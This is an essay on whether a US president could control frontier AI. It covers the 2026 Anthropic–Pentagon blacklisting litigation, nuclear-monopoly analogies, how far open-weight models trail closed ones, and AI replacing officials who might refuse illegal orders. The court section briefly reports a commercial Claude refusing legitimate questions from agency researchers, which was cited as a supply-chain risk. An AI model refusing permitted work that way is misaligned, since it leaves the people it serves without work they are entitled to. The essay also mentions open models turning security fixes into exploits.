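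Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon cut off Claude or refused to authorise it.

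Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael described it as a hostile party. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One statute, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military computer systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under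 FASCSA* explains.

Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge under the 2010 statute in San Francisco. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the ban, which she said appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). On 27 August she gave final judgment for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the statute.

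The government's technical case was no longer credible by then. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But neither side disputed in court that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so its two restrictions were only promises in a contract.

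Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the administration had violated the separation of powers (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). Anthropic won on its own rights to speak and to be heard, and on statutory limits. The ruling therefore does little to protect Congress's role in decisions about AI.

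On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the secretary's judgment only had to be reasonable and that the risk didn't have to involve malice. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 statute required malicious intent too.

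The courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the government's actions to the failed contract talks and saw no causal connection with Anthropic's public statements.

The evidence for the risk looks thin. Lin's order records that the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. It also records that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises concerns about how far the majority's reasoning extends, asking whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk.

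On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A separate case before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, was still open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

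For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures. The administration hasn't been consistent either. The press reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) interpreted this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

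Even if the administration won completely in court, the president would not control Claude. Excluding a supplier reduces the government's use of its models, but the company still owns them and decides when to release new ones. The export controls of June 2026 came closer to a presidential veto, because Anthropic had to disable two models for everyone. The administration lifted the controls a few weeks later after agreeing on guardrails with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

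### Whether the dispute bears out Thompson's prediction

Within days of the ban, Ben Thompson argued that no government would let a private owner of nuclear weapons dictate terms to its armed forces. He concluded, in a passage that the technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes, that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

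By the end of November neither had happened. Anthropic had kept its two restrictions and had recently listed its shares, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. But this doesn't refute Thompson's conditional prediction, since he accepted that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military.

The dispute is also weaker evidence for Thompson's prediction than it first appears. If Lin is right about the motive, the government punished a critic, which it might also have done to a company that didn't make AI. If the D.C. Circuit's majority is right, the government reacted to a supplier that wanted to limit military use, which is closer to what Thompson describes.

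OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In July it said that its contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from a competitor, so it can't have found the limits alone intolerable. But this is OpenAI's own description, and Amodei, who was criticising a rival, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum.

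Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, generalises Thompson's prediction. He argues that a state can't enforce its laws if it lets someone else command greater force, so it will try to take control of frontier AI once that becomes a weapon of mass destruction. If Amodei's company built an obedient superintelligence, Smith writes, Amodei would become "the Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted the title. If several companies built one, their chief executives would become warlords, and the elected government would be one more subordinate organisation.

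This would be a good reason for the state to act, but only if AI becomes that powerful, remains obedient and stays in very few hands. Smith also moves from forecast to advice when he recommends that Anthropic submit. A company might reasonably submit because it can't win, even if the government wasn't entitled to make the demand.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, separates these questions more carefully in an essay that Noahpinion quotes at length. He agrees that a private company should probably not set policy limits for the military and that the military should probably not accept them. But both the Biden and Trump administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms. Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and explained why. He argues that the government showed every investor that private property is safe only until the government wants it when it threatened the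 company's business with everyone else.

Ball and Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so neither was a detached observer. Still, their distinction between refusing to buy and punishing a refusal to sell is convincing. It lets the military avoid depending on a supplier it distrusts without giving officials power over the supplier's other customers.

### Which part of the state should decide

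Thompson's first option gives Congress a part in these decisions, but Trump's order left Congress out. In it, he declared that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people alone would determine the future of the armed forces. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, likewise wants decisions about the conduct of war to stay with officials accountable to the president and the people.

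That argument is reasonable for a decision about a particular operation, such as whether to attack a certain target tonight. It is much weaker for a general rule on whether the government may use AI to monitor its own citizens, which is a civil liberties question that Congress can settle by statute. Gruber agrees with Thompson that elected leaders, not company executives, should set defence policy, but he thinks Congress has been absent from the dispute. He notes that even the name "Department of War" is the administration's own, since only Congress can change the department's legal name.

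The 1946 Act is a useful precedent because it shows that a state monopoly need not be a presidential one. The monopoly it created was about as complete as any a democracy has established in peacetime, yet Congress wrote the rules and gave ownership to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm a16z also blurs this distinction with his central thought experiment. He asks readers to imagine that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds has built the only atomic bombs. Truman wants to buy two, but the company will sell him only bombs with a kill switch that disarms them over any populated area. McBombalds keeps its own arsenal and can turn off the switch. Torenberg asks what Truman should do, and argues that critics of the government must explain why someone else deserves this power.

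The story makes the Pentagon's position easy to understand, but it differs from the real dispute in important ways. Anthropic had no kill switch on the models it gave the Pentagon. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, whereas Truman in the story has only one. Torenberg's choice between a company and "America" leaves out the question of who acts for America. Truman could ask Congress to take over all atomic weapons by law and set conditions on their use, which is roughly what Congress did in 1946.

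### The bomb and the factory

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that a government would not tolerate a private nuclear monopolist with a veto. But he argues that AI is less like a nuclear bomb, which does one thing, than like industrialisation, which changed the entire economy. Industrialisation also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the bomb. Free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, not by giving the state the right to take over any factory it wanted.

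His history is right about ordinary peacetime but leaves out war. Governments directed factories on a huge scale in both world wars, and the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic dates from the Korean War. So the comparison with industrialisation suggests that private ownership of AI may last only until a serious emergency.

By 1954, Congress had decided that the government didn't need to own all nuclear technology, and it allowed licensed private reactors while keeping the government's monopoly on weapons. This division worked partly because reactors and bombs are separate objects, and inspectors can measure and account for the fuel. The same AI model can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, so a similar division for AI would have to depend on how people use a model, which is much harder to inspect than a shipment of uranium.

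Patel therefore wants laws against specific destructive uses of AI and against government abuses such as a surveillance state. He distrusts a broader regulator because terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are vague. An administration could label a model manipulative for criticising its tariff policy, or a security threat for refusing to assist with surveillance. This worry is credible because officials stretched a law about sabotage in their treatment of Anthropic.

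But prohibitions on use work mainly by punishing people afterwards, and punishing someone who released a deadly virus would not bring back the people it killed. Licensing can prevent harm, but it also lets an official withhold permission without proving in court that anyone did anything wrong. Much depends on the details of the law, including whether it names particular risks and lets companies appeal.

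Patel and Thompson's main factual disagreement is over how many companies will be able to build the most powerful AI. Patel expects many competitors, so the government can always contract with another one. He concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead were insurmountable, it should not be a private company. Several companies are near the frontier in 2026, which favours Patel for now. If AI systems start to speed up their own development, a small lead might grow into one that nobody can close, and Patel's argument would then support a state takeover.

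### How far owners can restrain a president

Private ownership did give Anthropic some ability to resist. Amodei kept his job, published his reasons and took the government to court. The head of a government laboratory who refused the same two uses could probably have been replaced within days, and if the work was classified, the public might never have learned of the disagreement.

The refusal did little to limit what the government can do with AI, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Patel expects that by 2028 officials could also use an open-weight model good enough to monitor camera footage, even if every leading developer refused. Having many companies therefore protects against a powerful executive at any one of them, but it makes each company's refusal less effective against the president. If only two or three companies could do the work, they could constrain him by all refusing,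 but a few unelected people would then hold the kind of power that worries Smith.

The president can also pressure an owner in many ways. Patel lists permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A company with more to lose than Anthropic had, or with weaker convictions, may give in quietly. Owners can also support a president's aims. A chief executive who admires the president could offer surveillance tools that Congress has never discussed, and private ownership would then increase presidential power.

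Companies can refuse for bad reasons too. Patel imagines a Democratic administration buying satellite internet for the military from Elon Musk, who reserves the right to cancel it if he decides that a war lacks Congress's approval. This would make Musk the judge of what Congress had authorised, though the condition may appeal to people who want Congress to control war. Patel says this is why he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms if he had been defence secretary.

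Private ownership has given company executives only part of the president's power. They can't arrest anyone, levy taxes or order an attack, and customers can leave them for a competitor. But they make decisions with large public consequences. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next models from November to January to improve security and alignment first. Voters and officials had no say in that delay, and they would have had none if he had decided to go faster.

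Private ownership is an unreliable check on a president. It can slow a president down and make a dispute public, which gives courts and legislators a chance to act. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would do more, because it would bind the government regardless of which model it used or what the supplier thought. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

### What a public shareholding would change

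The government could also take minority stakes in AI companies. Whether that would strengthen the president depends mostly on who votes the shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for money the government had already awarded the company, mainly as grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The agreement gave the president little formal control over Intel, but it showed that an administration can acquire a large stake in a company without a new vote in Congress.

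A public shareholding intended to spread the profits of AI could also give the president influence over AI companies, depending on who voted the shares. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares to a national fund, which would distribute money and shares to adult citizens. After ten years the fund and the citizens would together own roughly a fifth of each company if nobody sold. The president would gain no control if citizens voted their own shares, but if his appointees voted them, he could influence the choice of directors and so perhaps which uses of AI a company refused.

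Even non-voting shares could create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from companies it also regulates. Officials deciding whether to delay a dangerous model would know that the delay might reduce the value of the public's investment.

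## Diffusion and general use: what a president could in fact monopolise

Taking over the AI companies would give a president a monopoly only if nobody could get equally good models elsewhere. The government faced little risk of this kind when it owned the American bomb. Every bomb needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large plants could produce, and Klyman and Piliero point out that it is relatively easy to notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges moving across borders. The bomb also had one use and no private customers, so the monopoly didn't deprive anyone of a product.

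The chips behind advanced AI are scarce and the data centres are hard to hide. But model weights are easy to copy, and AI has many uses and customers in nearly every industry.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Hatz's review found that proposals to control AI as governments control nuclear material mostly focus on chips. The chip supply chain depends on very few companies. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines it depends on the Dutch company ASML to supply, and Nvidia designs most of the chips TSMC makes.

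American companies also have most of the compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same ratio for the two countries' top laboratories, counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much smaller ratio of five to one. It expects that advantage to give the United States a lead of only three to six months, partly because many companies each hold a share of the chips.

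Controlling chips gives a government a weaker monopoly than controlling fissile material. Every bomb contains fissile material, so a government that controls the material controls the number of bombs. A trained model is a file of weights that can be copied for almost nothing. Control of chips therefore limits who can train the next model and how many copies anyone can run, but not who has the weights.

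Unlike centrifuges, chips can also be rented over the internet from another country, and Chinese companies have relied on data centres elsewhere in Asia to do this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on such rentals, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Chip controls are therefore only partly effective. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling and expects Chinese chipmakers to catch up eventually. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks.

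### Copies, uses and customers

By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than a billion times, according to the newsletter Technically. Many of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, but there are still too many copies for any government to find and delete. Even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, downloaded the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

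Klyman and Piliero write that the United States can cooperate on nuclear energy with nearly 50 countries while asking them to forgo the steps that produce bomb material, because reactors can run without those steps. AI has no equivalent step to forbid. For example, a model that can't understand a security flaw well enough to exploit it is also less useful for repairing it. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

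A state monopoly would also take AI away from people who already use it. ChatGPT has more than 760 million weekly users, according to the comparison in 80,000 Hours, whereas no business was using atomic bombs when the state monopolised them in 1946.

The compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities also falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Less than six months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 148 with about one-eleventh of the training compute, though Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

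Users pay less too. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. That August, it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Even the newest models are sometimes cheaper than those they replace. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges 20 percent less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. None of these figures gives a reliable yearly rate of decline, because companies may sell below cost and a cheap model may have been trained on the outputs of an expensive one.

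### How far free models trail the best closed ones

On Epoch AI's combined score, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

Government testers have found longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish implied a lag of only two months. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit the test results, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference, θ − δ. It then calculates the lag from the date when American models first reached the same ability.

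The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to score well on public benchmarks, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can make the models look worse than they are.

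Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier in hacking ability are fairly consistent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so these figures also indicate how close China is to the United States. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in a coding contest. That claim was premature, because the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. By November, Tom's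 Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same month, would solve half the time.

### If the government seized the laboratories today

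Suppose the government seized every American frontier laboratory in early December 2026 and kept their models for itself. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and nobody outside the company can download it. Adding each measured lag to the release date gives a rough estimate of when a freely available model would match it.

| Lag | Source | Free model matches Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
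| 93 days | Raschka | 10 February 2027 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI | March 2027 |
| 6–7 months (hacking only) | Epoch AI | May or June 2027 |
| 8 months | CAISI | July 2027 |
| 9 months (possible future gap) | Tom's Hardware | August 2027 |

The government would also acquire the companies' unreleased models. ChinaTalk estimates that counting these adds about two months to the American lead over China. If so, the lead would last roughly five to eleven months from the day of the seizure.

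This calculation assumes that open-weight developers keep up their recent pace. A measured lag is the number of months since the leaders were where the followers are now, but the duration of a seized lead would depend on future progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also draws this distinction. If the seized laboratories kept improving their models at the old pace, the government would stay several months ahead indefinitely, but it would have exclusive use of each new ability for only those months.

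The most promising way to lengthen the lead would be to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. The institute estimates that distillation, or training on a better model's answers, shortens that lead by about six and a half months. There is little evidence for the second figure, but if it is right, ending distillation could roughly double the lead, although not at once, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned.

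A government that stopped selling access to its models would end most distillation, but it would also lose the revenue that pays for chips. It might lose a technical advantage too, since Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may be pulling ahead by training on user feedback. The government may not need to seize anything to make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

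Stricter chip controls would also help widen the American lead. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from them, argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Pooling the American companies' chips might widen the lead further, which is one argument for merging the laboratories.

Banning American open-weight models would do very little, because the best free model is Chinese and Amazon's is almost three months further behind. The lead over free models would grow much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. They have a financial reason to stop, since 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba already sells its new Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. How long a president's monopoly lasted would therefore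 depend partly on Chinese companies' business decisions.

### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong frame

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear comparison is a mistake because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. Patel's comparison of AI with industrialisation rests on the same idea. Nuclear controls work as an export cartel, whose members must control something that others can't get elsewhere. According to AI Frontiers, chips don't meet that condition because some get past the controls, substitutes will appear, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

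The commentary also argues that the bomb's value is binary, because even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so one old, crude model does not have that effect, and a cartel has no single threshold to guard. If free models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best ones also achieves less. AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

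This is a strong objection to plans for keeping AI from other countries. It is less decisive about presidential power, because a president doesn't need a worldwide monopoly to be powerful at home. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly of the bomb, but it did not give a bomb to any American outside the government or change Truman's authority over the American weapons.

When the Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of a model, a congressional committee, a state attorney general or a newspaper can run it the same day if they can rent the chips. Published weights therefore threaten a domestic monopoly more than foreign progress does. If Chinese companies matched the American frontier but kept their models private, a president could still have more capable AI than anyone else in the United States.

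### Old models spread, new ones may not

People who take the nuclear comparison seriously can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still argue that it doesn't matter much who has last year's models if a few actors keep control of the newest ones and the compute to run them.

The gap is widest in some of the areas that matter most in a conflict. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a test of building attacks against the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, they scored 98.6 and 99.5 percent.

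A government that has a model's weights also needs chips to run it. If two governments had the same model, the one with 16 times the compute could run about 16 times as many copies to search for flaws in the other's networks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related point by comparing compute to factory equipment. Export controls may fail to prevent one impressive training run and still hold back the industry as a whole.

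The reply is strongest if AI begins to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's four-month lag equals eight points on its index, or two points a month. If the leaders' models began gaining four points a month while the followers' still gained two, the gap after a year would be 32 points, or 16 months of progress for the followers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks something like this has already begun. In July he put Kimi K3 about six months behind, closer than earlier models, but added that "the months are denser now". AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although it considers the concept ambiguous and unproven.

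That scenario requires that the followers not speed up too. Their own models would help them with research, and as long as they could learn from the leaders' products, faster progress at the frontier would give them better material to copy. A government could prevent some of this by keeping the newest models secret, but people who change jobs would still spread ideas.

The value of a lead also depends on the task. An agency checking tax returns needs a model that is accurate enough, and once a free model meets that standard, a better one adds little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. But in a contest, such as breaking into a network that someone else's AI is defending, even a small advantage may be decisive. The reply is therefore most convincing about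 cyberwarfare and intelligence, where presidents already have the most freedom to act alone.

### What is left to control

Because AI models spread, a president could not have exclusive possession of AI in general. Even if he seized every American laboratory, he would not have the monopoly that Truman had on atomic weapons in 1946, because his opponents at home could run a model only months behind his. A veto over models could stop future releases but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

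A president could still gain control of the leading models, because few companies can build them and nobody else has the weights. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how quickly a president can cut off access to a closed model. But the leading models would keep changing, so he would have to keep funding the research to stay ahead.

Control of chips would probably last longer than control of any model. The largest open-weight models need hardware that most people can only rent, such as the Nvidia data-centre chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. If the government told cloud companies which models they could host, a newspaper might keep its copy of the weights but have nowhere to run it at scale. Such a rule would not cover models that fit on consumer hardware, but those may be up to a year behind. Companies own the chips today, and export rules mainly target foreign users,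 so a president would need other legal powers to control how Americans use the chips.

A president does not need a monopoly on AI to decide how federal agencies use it. Diffusion may even strengthen this power, because an agency can run an open-weight model without a supplier's consent.

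## AI as an instrument of government: a power the bomb never gave

An agency that can run a model without a supplier's consent can use it for the ordinary work of government. The nuclear comparison may understate this danger, because a bomb can't read mail, enforce a law or replace an official. Truman commanded the most destructive weapon yet built, but he still needed clerks to collect taxes, police to make arrests and soldiers to fight in Korea, and any of them could refuse, stall or resign.

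A president can launch nuclear weapons with only a few willing crews, even if others refuse. Few other acts of government require so little cooperation. AI could make presidents similarly independent of officials in tax audits, deportations and policing, because it can do some of the work that people do now.

### Schlesinger's instruction to the generals

The best-known attempt to put human judgement between a president and his weapons came in August 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign over Watergate. In the usual story, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear launch order from Nixon. According to TIME, Nixon had reportedly alarmed people by saying he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

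There is fairly good evidence that Schlesinger took some action to control how White House orders reached the military. Two weeks after Nixon's resignation, newspapers reported that he and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had kept unusually close control over military orders. According to the Department of Defense's official history, the new president, Gerald Ford, discovered that Schlesinger himself was the source of the reports and called his conduct "inexcusable". Schlesinger later told the department's historians that he had given instructions to bring him any White House order that bypassed him and not to act on it.

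In 1983, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported a second witness's account. *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983), UPI's summary of his article, reports that Schlesinger asked Brown to promise that no chief would respond to a White House order to use force without immediately informing him. One of the chiefs, whom Hersh did not name, said they sat looking at their fingernails in shock, and that if they agreed on anything, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued".

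The evidence that the instruction covered nuclear weapons is much weaker. Schlesinger's own account mentions "any order", and the newspapers described a fear that Nixon might use troops to stay in power. An aide did ask Schlesinger that spring whether a president could launch nuclear weapons without his defence secretary knowing, so he had probably thought about the subject. In 2022 the journalist Garrett Graff claimed to have found the missing proof, an officer from a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria who remembered the order. But the officer is anonymous, and the wording he recalled for Graff, which Axios' *First look* (2022) prints, requires Kissinger to co-sign any troop deployment but does not mention nuclear weapons. Such an order would also have been odd coming from Schlesinger, who two months earlier had told his staff to accept no guidance from Kissinger's department on any subject.

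History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* dismisses the story, noting that it comes from Schlesinger and that no document supports it. TIME attributes this argument to the historian Stanley Kutler. Brown sent commanders a message the day before the resignation, but it only advised more vigilance. Still, calling the story untrue goes too far, given what the unnamed chief told Hersh. The Department of Defense's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the closing chapter of the official history, accepts that Schlesinger arranged to vet White House orders and perhaps cancel them. He probably asked the chiefs to warn him about unusual orders, but nobody has shown that he gave a specific instruction about nuclear ones.

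Nobody knows whether the arrangement would have worked, because Nixon gave no such order. Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* notes that neither the defence secretary nor the Joint Chiefs were in the chain of command for nuclear orders, so a launch order could have bypassed them. General Mark Milley reportedly tried something similar late in Trump's first term. He asked senior officers to consult him before acting on an order to attack, and had each agree aloud, according to an opinion piece in The Japan Times (2021).

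A better-documented refusal came in October 1973, when Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the public learned from the refusals that something was wrong. If software had been doing Richardson's job, it would not have alerted the public by resigning.

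Refusal also protects people because officials decide separately. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of ten officials, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 11 percent. If ten copies of one AI model did those jobs, each with the same 20 percent chance of refusing, they would probably all comply or all refuse, so the order would succeed nearly 80 percent of the time. The real gap is smaller, because officials influence each other and a president can replace the ones who refuse.

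### Enforcing every law

Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* centres on this dependence on people. He claims that practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional ones, and that AI removes those practical limits. Some of the mechanisms he describes concern emergencies and secret military systems, while three concern everyday government: perfect enforcement, information dominance and central control of the bureaucracy. The first two increase what a president can do, and the third determines how the whole executive branch uses its powers.

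Rozenshtein worked as a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, so he knows the bureaucracy firsthand. LawAI, a legal research institute where he is an affiliate, lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, so he now also has a stake in the AI industry.

Rozenshtein's argument about enforcement starts from the fact that the United States has far more rules than officials can enforce. Prosecutors choose their cases and agencies set priorities, which leaves room for mercy and common sense. If AI can detect every violation cheaply, officials no longer have to choose. He imagines a president who directs the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. Immigration officers then carry out millions of the system's instructions.

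He thinks the Constitution might permit this. It requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and a president could say he is only being thorough. Treating identical violations alike might even satisfy the guarantee of equal protection better than the present system. But the result would be harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set severe penalties assuming officials would ignore most minor cases.

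The example understates the gap between detection and enforcement. Even with a list of every overstayer, a government would still need officers, cells and judges to arrest, hold and deport them. Automation would go furthest where the penalty is a computer entry, such as a tax bill, a fine or a cancelled benefit.

Enforcing everything would also hurt a president politically, since he would have to penalise his own supporters. Selective enforcement looks more tempting, because a president with a complete list of violations could pursue his critics, each for a real offence, while ignoring his friends' violations. This would take much less manpower than Rozenshtein's example, so it could happen sooner.

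### Flooding the public debate

The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment's free speech clause does not restrict what the government says. Rozenshtein argues that this rule was harmless while every message took staff time and money. AI can write messages for almost nothing and adapt them to each reader, and the rule does not limit how many the government can send.

He sets his example in 2027, when Congress is investigating a presidential scandal. A "Presidential AI Response System" identifies persuadable groups and tests messages on them. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety sees fake local crime statistics and reads claims that the investigation threatens police funding. A neighbour who studies law reads that partisan witch hunts undermine due process. The administration also persuades social media companies to rank news of the hearings lower, and it publishes so much that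 it drowns out everyone else.

Part of this scheme still needs the companies' cooperation, because they could refuse to bury the hearings. The rule about government speech would not protect officials who coerced them, since suppressing someone else's speech is different from speaking. The rest does not need the companies, but its effect depends on whether people read and believe the messages, and a flood of government content might make them distrust all of it.

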